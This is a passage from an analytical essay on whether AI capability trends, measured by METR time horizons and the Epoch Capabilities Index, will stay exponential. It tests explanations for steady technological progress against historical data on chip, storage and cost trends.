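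The newest values are the least certain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. The new set has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them. METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. In March 2026 a correction to METR's statistical method lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A month later it said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust either. Mythos Preview is still the last point on the chart, so the series has no firm value for the strongest models of 2026.

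### One course of progress on three scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index rates AI models in a similar way but doesn't use how long tasks take humans. A statistical model gives each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model an ability based on which AI models do well on which benchmarks, so a point on the index has no meaning outside it.

The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts recent growth at about 15 points a year, close to the later estimate of 14 above. Before April 2024 the index rose about half as fast, so the scores look like two straight lines, the second steeper than the first.

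A small example shows how the same progress can look linear on such an index and exponential in hours. Suppose that a task's difficulty is the base-2 logarithm of the minutes it takes a person, and that a model's ability rises by two points a year. Using METR's formula with $b = 1$ gives these results:

| Year | Ability | Time horizon | Success on 64-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 minutes | 2% |
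| 1 | 4 | 16 minutes | 12% |
| 2 | 6 | 64 minutes | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 4.3 hours | 88% |
| 4 | 10 | 17 hours | 98% |

All three columns describe the same model family, but ability grows linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially, and the success rate follows an S-curve. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define capability, for convenience, as $e$ raised to the index score, so a linear rise of 14 points a year becomes exponential growth of about 1.2 million-fold a year. They note that this choice doesn't affect their conclusions about acceleration.

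The exponential form of the time-horizon trend is therefore partly a result of measuring in hours. But the choice of unit doesn't explain why growth should be steady on either scale. It also doesn't guarantee that every doubling of the time horizon is an equal improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* tests this by estimating how hard each task was for AI models. Difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

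This could explain some of the fast growth since 2024, because GPT-4o had a time horizon of only about five minutes when it came out in May of that year. But it can't explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and GPT-5, released 164 days later, reached 214 minutes. That is a doubling time of 89 days, and both models were already above the easy stretch. Two models are a small sample, but the Epoch index, which doesn't use human times, also started rising faster in 2024.

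### Exponential compute with logarithmic returns

The simplest explanation of a straight line on the Epoch index is that multiplying compute by a given factor adds a fixed number of points, as neural scaling laws would suggest, and that developers keep multiplying compute. Cunningham and colleagues find that a model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute rises by a factor of $e$, or about 15 points for a factor of ten. If compute grows fivefold a year, it would add about 10 points a year.

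If better algorithms have the same effect as tripling compute every year, they add another 7 points. The total, between 17 and 18, is somewhat above the 14 or 15 points that Epoch AI observes. One likely reason is double counting. Newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so a simple comparison between models includes some of the algorithms' effect in the estimate for compute.

On this account, slower growth in compute would make the line less steep but not flat. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, about what Nesov expects from better hardware alone, it would add about 2 points a year, and algorithms would add 7 more if they kept improving at the same pace.

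### When algorithms depend on compute too

Algorithms might not keep that pace, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model around this dependence. Let $Y$ be the time horizon, $C$ training compute, $E$ the compute for experiments and $A$ algorithmic efficiency. Then

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

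where $\beta$ measures how much harder it gets to find improvements and $\lambda$ how much extra experiments help. If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, growth in algorithmic efficiency settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. This is the same reasoning as for researchers and transistor counts.

Suppose also that training and experiments use compute that grows at the same rate $g$, and that the time horizon is proportional to $(AC)^\gamma$. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

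$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon, because training runs and algorithms both slow down.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of models. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four powers of ten. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after the researchers adjusted for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. The exponent $\gamma$ was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

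This is better evidence than the historical record, in which compute, algorithms and time all rose together. But it covers only two model families, Qwen and Llama, and the line flattened at the top. The time horizons for Qwen were inferred from other benchmarks. The Llama models were run on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually runs them.

The estimates also suggest that the effect of slower compute growth depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows with it. They put growth in algorithmic efficiency at about 3.5-fold a year. With training compute growing 4.4-fold a year, the time horizon doubles every 204 days, which matches METR's trend because the 3.5 figure was derived from it. If compute growth fell to 1.4-fold a year and algorithms kept improving as before, the doubling time would rise to about a year. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth,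 it would rise to about two and a half years.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Both delays would be longer if returns to compute flatten, as their data weakly suggest.

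They acknowledge that their main assumption is contestable. If researchers' labour also matters, halving compute growth reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, but the model doesn't allow for AI systems speeding up research without more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% (range 31% to 71%) of growth in the time horizon. If that share didn't depend on compute at all, halving compute growth would cut that growth by only about a quarter.

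The model also fits recent data poorly. Training compute for the largest AI models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2018, with no sign of a jump in 2024. If the time horizon depended only on compute growth, it should not have started doubling more than twice as fast. Either developers found a better way to use compute, such as the new training in reasoning, or the measurements overstate the change.

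### Fewer errors, longer tasks

Time horizons can grow quickly even when models improve in ways that are hard to notice on short tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute that the task would take a person. If the failure rate is $h$ per minute, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$, and its time horizon, are

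$$S(t) = e^{-ht}, \qquad T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{h}$$

The time horizon is then a half-life. A model with a failure rate of 1% per minute has a time horizon of 69 minutes. Halving that rate to 0.5% raises its success rate on one-minute tasks only from 99% to 99.5%, but doubles its time horizon.

The model explains why a two-day task is harder than two separate one-day tasks. An AI with a 50% chance of finishing each day's work has a 25% chance of finishing both days' work. The model also explains why time horizons at 50% and 80% success have doubled at almost the same pace, since halving the failure rate doubles both. It predicts that the 80% time horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% one. METR measured a ratio of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 15 and 59 minutes.

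On Ord's account, exponential growth in the time horizon means that the failure rate falls by a constant percentage each year, about 70% at METR's original pace. Growing compute could explain this steady fall, because with a $\gamma$ of 0.45 the failure rate halves whenever training compute and algorithms together improve 4.6-fold. If compute growth slowed, each halving would take longer.

Slower progress would delay high reliability the most. With a doubling time of seven months, the 99% time horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If the doubling time rose to 14 months, the gap would grow to roughly seven years. This is also why Whitfill and colleagues find longer delays at higher success rates.

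If the failure rate instead fell by equal *amounts*, growth would be faster than exponential. A failure rate that started at 1% per minute and fell by 0.2 percentage points a year would give time horizons of 69, 87, 116, 173 and 347 minutes, then an infinite one after five years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* similarly notes that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon because it could complete tasks of any length. If AI reaches that level, time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

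It is doubtful that the failure rate is constant within a task. Ord himself reads METR's data as showing that people are an exception. They finished about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate would predict 0.4% for the 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives about 6%, but he halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when his model requires squaring it.) In 2026 he concluded that AI models' failure rates probably also fall as a task goes on.

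*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't settle whether the failure rate declines during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If a model's chance of success halves every 10 minutes on half of the tasks and every 100 minutes on the rest, overall success falls by 28% over the first 10 minutes, but by only 7% between 100 and 110 minutes, because almost all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks. The failure rate seems to decline even though it is constant on every task.

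Repeated attempts can help, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to allow for these differences and found no good evidence that failure rates decline within tasks for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested that failure rates rise. But that result disappeared in the newer data for tasks with measured human times, and the method relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

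If failures become rarer as a task goes on, a given cut in the failure rate lengthens the time horizon by more than Ord's formula predicts. A steady percentage fall in the failure rate still makes the horizon grow exponentially, though at a different rate, as long as the pattern of failures within tasks stays the same.

### Tests that resemble training

METR researcher Joel Becker, who co-authored the compute model, suggests in a Substack essay (as joelbkr) that the measured trend might also be steeper than progress in general. Many people attribute the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it attempt problems and rewarding success. Becker is sceptical of this explanation and gives three others.

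His main explanation is that METR's tasks increasingly resemble the tasks developers use for training, because both need an easy, automatic way to check answers. If so, the progress is real but covers a shrinking part of the work people do, and a more representative set of tasks would show slower growth. Some of METR's longer tasks may also favour AI models because a model can run the scoring program repeatedly while it works. Finally, the break might be luck, since METR's series has the equivalent of only about 20 independent data points, though luck becomes less plausible as more models arrive.

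The Epoch index combines many benchmarks and also began rising faster in 2024, which is some evidence that the speedup isn't specific to METR's tasks. But most benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, so they could have the same bias as METR's tasks.

This explanation makes the weakest prediction about a compute slowdown of those covered here. Developers could keep raising scores on familiar kinds of task by building more training problems, while progress elsewhere slowed along with compute. Becker expects a similar split if reinforcement learning caused the break, with pre-training improving every skill at once and post-training adding further gains in fields the developer chose to pay for, such as software engineering.

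Those extra gains may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the January figures, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. Until then, developers can expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets.

### Straight line, S-curve or something faster

Despite his doubts about the break, Becker defends the habit of extending straight lines on logarithmic charts. He thinks few people come to trust it through argument, and that most do so after noticing that extrapolated lines were more accurate than their own guesses about AI. He also starts by assuming that abilities differ in level but improve at similar rates, doubling every three to seven months. In a METR comparison he cites, models were much worse at operating a computer by sight than at other kinds of task, but improved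 about as fast. He says the essay mostly illustrates the intuition rather than providing evidence for it. A forecaster's memory of successful lines may also be subject to the selection bias that readers raised in 2011.

Becker's rule also doesn't specify which trend line to extend. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. From there, the time horizon would reach 16 hours in October 2026 if it doubled every 196 days, or in February 2026 if it doubled every 89 days. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and found a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is much closer to the faster trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, notes that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

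The same result is strong evidence against the S-curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which was fitted to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's growth began to slow on 6 June 2025, the point at which a curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling. The best models of that spring and summer had time horizons of 94 and 138 minutes on METR's old tasks, so the ceiling was probably between three and five hours. Within months, Mythos Preview had a time horizon several times longer than that.

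The S-curve's advantage was also weaker than it looked. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but this comparison used errors in the time horizon itself, which the S-curve was fitted to minimise. METR had fitted its line to minimise errors in the *logarithm* of the time horizon. The paper acknowledges that the two fits aren't directly comparable and that its aim was to show how fragile the forecasts are.

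Its second model treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. In this fit, growth in base models began to slow in November 2024, and growth in reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026. Overall growth can look exponential as long as a new technology takes off when an old one levels off. This could explain the speed-up of 2024, but it implies that the trend will continue only if developers keep finding new technologies in time, and the model doesn't explain why they would.

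METR's doubling times fell from 196 to 131 to 89 days because METR left out more of the early years each time. A single change of pace in 2024 would produce the same pattern, so the shrinking doubling times don't establish that growth is faster than exponential. In the 2025 paper, an exponential curve fitted substantially better than a hyperbolic one, but that comparison came before most of the fast growth. METR's tasks stop giving reliable values at 16 hours, so its series can't show whether growth has sped up again.

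### Is AI's help with research strong enough to bend the trend?

The best reason to expect an upward bend is that AI models now help build their successors. The 2025 METR paper predicted substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and Mythos Preview's time horizon was close to that. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this help would make progress *self-sustaining*, meaning it would keep accelerating even if developers added no more researchers or compute. As in the equation for self-feeding growth, there is a threshold below which progress fades unless inputs grow.

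Their condition multiplies three numbers. The first is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort, which they put at about 1 because each has roughly tripled every year. The second, $r$, is how much one extra point on the Epoch index raises research effort, in logarithms. The third is the 6.5 points that models gain when efficiency rises by a factor of $e$. Acceleration sustains itself if

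$$1 \times r \times 6.5 > 1$$

which requires $r$ to be above about 0.15. Each new point on the index must therefore make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching between them raised its research productivity by that much.

The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point.

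The threshold is uncertain too. They cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% from Anthropic's survey. Other changes would raise the threshold. For example, research effort may have grown faster than assumed, which would mean each unit of effort has achieved less. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

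Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9% per point, the feedback is a little over half as strong as the threshold level. In the long run, it would multiply the growth in algorithmic efficiency from more researchers and experiments by about 2.3, much as price feedback amplifies outside growth in demand. Slower growth in compute would still slow progress, because there would be less growth to amplify. Above the threshold, progress could accelerate even with constant compute, contrary to the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

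AI's contribution to AI research also seems to be growing. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Experiments could still slow research, because even a faster researcher has to wait for the same chips, and some new algorithms improve results only in very large training runs.

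Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in narrow skills, such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer quickly. The core feedback loop needs only the skills that help improve algorithms. METR's tasks test many of the same skills, so time horizons could begin to grow faster than exponentially while progress on most other work continued on its earlier trend.

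## Tests that separate the explanations

Explanations based on deliberate targets, logarithmic perception, feedback and rising effort lead to different predictions about setbacks, trends nobody knew of, why some technologies improve faster than others, and why trends end.

### Whether a lost year comes back

Suppose an index of computing performance starts at 100 and doubles every two years, which takes it to 3,200 in year ten. Now suppose the industry makes no progress at all in the first year. Where the index stands in year ten depends on what drives its growth:

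| What drives growth | Level in year ten |
|---|---|
| Progress that feeds on itself | 2,263 |
| Research effort that keeps rising as planned | about 2,650 |
| Companies steering back to a fixed line | 3,200 |

After a setback that delays the index by a year, the index stays a year behind its earlier trend if progress feeds on itself. The same happens if engineers aim for a fixed percentage improvement over their last product, or if planners redraw the target line after the setback.

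The figure for research effort uses the growth model from Bloom and colleagues with their numbers for chips. Progress in that model speeds up after a setback, but half the loss remains ten years later.

The best evidence on this comes from Farmer and Lafond. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they repeatedly took a date in the past, estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

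If costs scatter around a fixed line, forecasts like these should be fairly accurate even at long range. Suppose the yearly change in cost typically differs from its average by about 10%. A 20-year forecast would then usually be off by a factor of about 1.6 if costs keep returning to the line, and 2.7 if shocks accumulate. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as accumulating shocks alone would produce.

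To explain the extra error, Farmer and Lafond let one year's shock affect the next year's change:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

This is the random walk described earlier, with $v_t$ for the year's shock and an added parameter, $\theta$, for the share of last year's shock that carries over. If costs scattered independently around a fixed line, $\theta$ would be $-1$, because each shock would vanish the following year. In a plain random walk it is 0. The value that best matched the forecast errors was 0.63. With that value, a shock that raises costs by 10% would raise them by roughly another 6% the next year, and they would stay higher. If companies were correcting their mistakes, we'd expect costs to fall back after the shock.

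The real carry-over may be smaller. When Farmer and Lafond estimated $\theta$ for each technology separately, the average was 0.27. A plain random walk recorded as yearly averages also gives about 0.27, because averaging spreads each shock over two years. Their average excludes eight technologies with estimates of exactly 1 or $-1$, which they regarded as probable failures of the method. Five were at $-1$, the value for a fixed line, but their records were only 8 to 18 years long and none was for computer hardware.

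So technologies in general don't seem to return quickly to a fixed line. This is less clear for chips, since 39 of the 53 technologies were chemicals or metals. The individual estimates for transistors (0.19) and DRAM (0.14), each from almost 40 years of data, show no quick return either. But a slower correction could easily be missed. If companies closed 30% of the gap to the line each year, the correlation between one year's change and the next would be only about $-0.15$, which yearly averaging could hide.

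The size of the shocks provides another check. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks. On their fitted line, a technology that improves as fast as DRAM has typical yearly shocks of a factor of 1.44, and DRAM's were 1.46. So DRAM's price was no steadier than expected for its rate of improvement, even though the 1992 semiconductor roadmap set explicit targets for DRAM. Transistor prices were steadier than expected, with shocks of a factor of 1.27 instead of 1.49.

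Both records track prices, but the roadmaps set dates for density. Memory prices also move with shortages and gluts, and both records cover a longer period than the roadmaps did. I therefore think the evidence against a fixed line is fairly strong for technology costs in general but weak for chip density.

Lafond and colleagues also tested Wright's law. If cumulative production determined cost, a product that was unusually expensive for its level of production should later return to the expected cost. They generally found no such return, though these tests are unreliable on short records. The result fits a version of learning in which new experience lowers cost from its current level.

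None of this is evidence against the effort account, because a recovery that takes ten years to make up half of a loss would be very hard to detect in records that often cover only 15 or 20 years.

Growth rates were steadier than cost levels. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved when they estimated the trend from more years of data, up to the 16 yearly changes used in their main comparison. This is the expected result if the underlying rate stays the same. A good explanation therefore needs to account for a roughly constant rate without implying that costs return to a fixed trend line after deviating from it.

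### Computing before Moore's law

Progress in computing around 1950 can't have come from people trying to keep up with Moore's law, which was first stated in 1965. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares the price of computing over more than 150 years, using data on 253 devices. It sets the speed of hand calculation at one unit, defined as adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying them in 80 seconds. For later machines, it links a series of more demanding tests. As a check, a colleague of Nordhaus timed a 1.7 GHz personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, and the result was within about 15% of the series' value for that computer.

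| Period | Yearly fall in the price of computing | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | under 1% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

In the two decades before Moore's 1965 article, the price of computing fell more than 6,000-fold at an almost constant rate. Growth was less regular after 1965 than in the 20 years before, which is the reverse of what we'd expect if a published trend kept the industry steady. (Nordhaus could not explain the slower progress of the 1960s and 1970s.)

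Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar goes back to about 1900 and covers electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Nordhaus found that prices hardly fell before a sharp break around 1944. His figures for the early decades don't support the view of the writer Kevin Kelly, who takes the chart as evidence of a steady exponential that lasted over a century without anyone noticing (The Technium, *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*). As late as 1946, a champion abacus user in Tokyo won four contests out of five against the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan.

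The early data are poor, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. But an error that size could not hide four decades of growth at the post-war rate. The exponential growth that started without a target therefore began in the mid-1940s and continued through vacuum tubes, transistors and the first integrated circuits.

The years before 1945 also fit Wright's law poorly. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had made about 8,200 calculating machines by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920, which is almost seven doublings of cumulative production. At the typical 20% fall per doubling, costs should have dropped by 78%. The pre-1945 trend implies a drop of about 11% over 20 years, or about 40% with a generous allowance for statistical error. However, Nordhaus included operating costs, which cheaper machines would not have reduced much.

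Kelly argues more broadly that exponential curves often begin long before anyone notices them. The density of magnetic storage began to rise exponentially in 1956, nearly a decade before Moore's article and about 50 years before anyone formulated Kryder's law, the storage industry's equivalent of Moore's law. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the cost of DNA sequencing, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence that the cost was falling exponentially. Kelly concludes that a self-fulfilling prophecy can't be the whole explanation.

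A defender of targets can answer that a company can have a plan without a public law. Kelly's own history of hard disks supports this. He reports that IBM set the pace from 1956 to 1991, increasing density by about 25% a year. IBM owned the patents, and this pace kept its profit margins comfortable. When smaller competitors began improving faster, IBM ordered its engineers in 1990 to achieve 60% a year. Research spending rose throughout the industry, and by the late 1990s density was growing more than 100% a year. If this account is right, the early, unnamed curve may have followed IBM's schedule.

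This is good evidence that decisions can change the growth rate, but IBM changed its schedule because competitors were already going faster. A defender could also point out that the price of computing fell fastest between 1985 and 1995, when the industry wrote its first roadmaps, but the timing is doubtful. Nordhaus's method allows the rate to change only once a decade, and it puts this change in 1985, seven years before the 1992 roadmap. The defence works best as a claim about how companies sustain or speed up an existing trend.

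### Why chips improve faster than batteries

If belief and a shared schedule were enough, makers of solar panels and batteries should have adopted Moore's law too. Kelly points out that a doubling every two years would have been worth billions of dollars to them. He goes too far when he says that solar prices haven't fallen exponentially, because Farmer and Lafond put the fall at about 10% a year since 1980. But the size of the difference still needs an explanation. Their estimates for the 53 improving technologies give these ranges:

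| Kind of technology | Number | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 1 | 57% |
| Electronic hardware and disks | 4 | 30–44% |
| Chemicals and metals | 39 | 1–11% |
| Energy | 4 | 4–10% |
| Consumer goods | 3 | 2–8% |
| Food | 2 | 2–3% |

Even the slowest-improving hardware, laser diodes, improved far faster than any of the chemicals, energy technologies, consumer goods or foods. Targets predict this gap only if we assume that each industry aimed for whatever rate it achieved. Logarithmic perception has the same problem, as Lienhard's differing rates showed.

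Basnet and Magee, drawing on work by the engineer Daniel Whitney, offer a physical reason why chips improve faster than machines that carry power. Machines that carry power are hard to divide into independent parts. Engineers have to match the part that sends power to the part that receives it, often give one part several jobs to keep the machine small, and deal with side effects such as corroding battery electrodes. Chips mainly carry information, so engineers can change one part with less disturbance to the rest. In Basnet and Magee's model, fewer interactions between parts mean faster improvement.

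In the same model, chips also benefit from scaling laws, because their performance rises steeply as their parts shrink. Kelly noticed that all the fast exponential trends he could find came from working at smaller scales, where energy matters little. Aircraft and skyscrapers, by contrast, need more energy and material as they grow.

This account correctly predicts that information technologies improve much faster than the rest. However, Basnet and Magee already knew many of the growth rates when they built their model. A stricter test would be to count the interactions in a new set of technologies and predict their growth rates before anyone measured them.

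Mark Kryder, the hard-disk executive after whom Kryder's law is named, gave Kelly a different explanation for why so many fast-improving technologies double every year or two. He said that a new product takes one or two years to develop, and that almost any engineer can deliver a twofold gain, while a five- or tenfold gain is very difficult. This is plausible for disks and chips, but it doesn't explain why car makers, who also bring out new models every few years, don't double fuel economy each time.

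Patents predict improvement rates better than any of these general arguments do. Benson and Magee, in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found that technologies improve faster when their patents are recent and important and when other inventors cite them soon after publication. Giorgio Triulzi, Jeff Alstott and Christopher Magee developed a method based on how central a technology's patents are in the citation network. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it, and technologies with more central patents tend to improve faster. Singh and colleagues used this method to produce their estimates of 1.9% to 228.8% a year.

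The patent results fit the idea that technologies advance by building on ideas from other technologies, since a central technology can use ideas from many fields. But cause and effect may run the other way. When a field advances quickly, inventors file new patents and cite each other's latest work, so patents could predict fast progress simply because they record it. The method also extrapolates from only 30 technologies with measured rates, which MIT News reports account for less than 15% of US patents.

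The amount of inventive activity predicts progress less well than its position in the network. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) gives evidence that costs can fall exponentially without exponential growth in patenting. This counts against a simple link between effort and progress, but patents measure effort badly, since an expensive research programme may produce fewer patents than a cheap one.

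Rising effort could still explain why technologies improve at different rates, if the difficulty of improving them grows faster for some than for others. But Bloom and colleagues infer this difficulty from the growth rate itself. Kryder guessed that doubling the growth rate of disk density would take somewhat less than twice the research money. IBM's experience supports his view that money can change the rate, but it doesn't explain why batteries never improved as fast as disks.

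### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster, and they used less power. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained how chip makers could get both benefits at once. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the clock speed. Suppose a new generation shrinks every dimension by 30%. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. If engineers also lower the voltage to 0.7 of its old value, each transistor uses

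$$0.7 \times 0.7^2 \times 1.4 \approx 0.5$$

times as much power. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip produces no more heat per square millimetre than before. This pattern is called Dennard scaling.

In the early 2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough to keep heat per square millimetre constant. A transistor needs a certain voltage to switch on, and each 0.1 volt cut from this threshold increases the current it leaks when off about tenfold. At a fixed voltage, a smaller transistor running 1.4 times faster uses as much power as the larger one it replaces. Each generation fits twice as many transistors in the same area, so heat per square millimetre doubles. Even at a constant clock speed, it rises by 40%.

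Nordhaus found that the typical clock speed of computers grew about 32% a year between the 1990s and the early 2000s. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, and Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version. By 2024, the fastest desktop processors had reached about 6 GHz, and only in short bursts. At the earlier growth rate, they would have reached nearly 1,000 GHz.

Clock speed levelled off while the number of transistors per chip went on doubling about every two years, although both trends involved the same companies, customers and factories. Companies still wanted faster chips, because a faster clock helps almost any program, whereas adding more processors to a chip helps only programs that can divide up their work. Intel had planned for and advertised higher speeds, and its customers were used to paying for them. Chip makers also kept gaining experience and spending more on research. The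 difference was that engineers could still make transistors smaller, but could no longer remove enough heat to run them much faster.

The end of rising clock speeds is strong evidence that no amount of demand, planning or accumulated experience can sustain a trend without physical room for improvement. Rising effort is harder to judge as an explanation, because companies moved their engineers to designs with several processors, and nobody recorded how much work still went into faster clocks. The effort explanation allows progress to stop when the next step costs more than it is worth. But if the work gets harder at a steady pace, the explanation predicts a gradual slowdown, and clock speed stopped rising within a few years.

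Breaks of this kind are common. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) describes 11 series with 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, many of which lasted decades. AI Impacts chose the periods by eye and did no statistical analysis, so the counts are rough, but they suggest that uninterrupted exponential progress is unusual.

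A trend can also end because people stop caring about it. The Technium gives the example of digital cameras, whose pixel counts grew exponentially for about a decade. Consumers then decided they had enough pixels and wanted faster sensors and better pictures in dim light. Physics probably contributed too, since smaller pixels catch less light, but the example suggests that a trend needs demand as well as physical room for improvement.

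### The explanations compared

The table treats each explanation as the main cause of the trend, so an explanation that fails a test may still contribute to the trend. "Supported" means the evidence fits the explanation, though it may fit another equally well. Perception has two untested cells because its predictions concern what people thought of successive products, which none of these studies measured. For learning and feedback, the mark on trends before Moore's law applies only to the years after 1945. Physical scope has its own row because it did best on the tests of rate differences and breaks, but it doesn't explain why progress should be exponential over time.

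| Explanation | Recovery from shocks | Trends nobody aimed at | Differences in rate | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets on a fixed line | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Logarithmic perception | Untested | Untested | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Learning and feedback | Supported | Supported | Untested | Contradicted |
| Rising effort | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
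| Physical scope and design | Untested | Supported | Supported | Supported |
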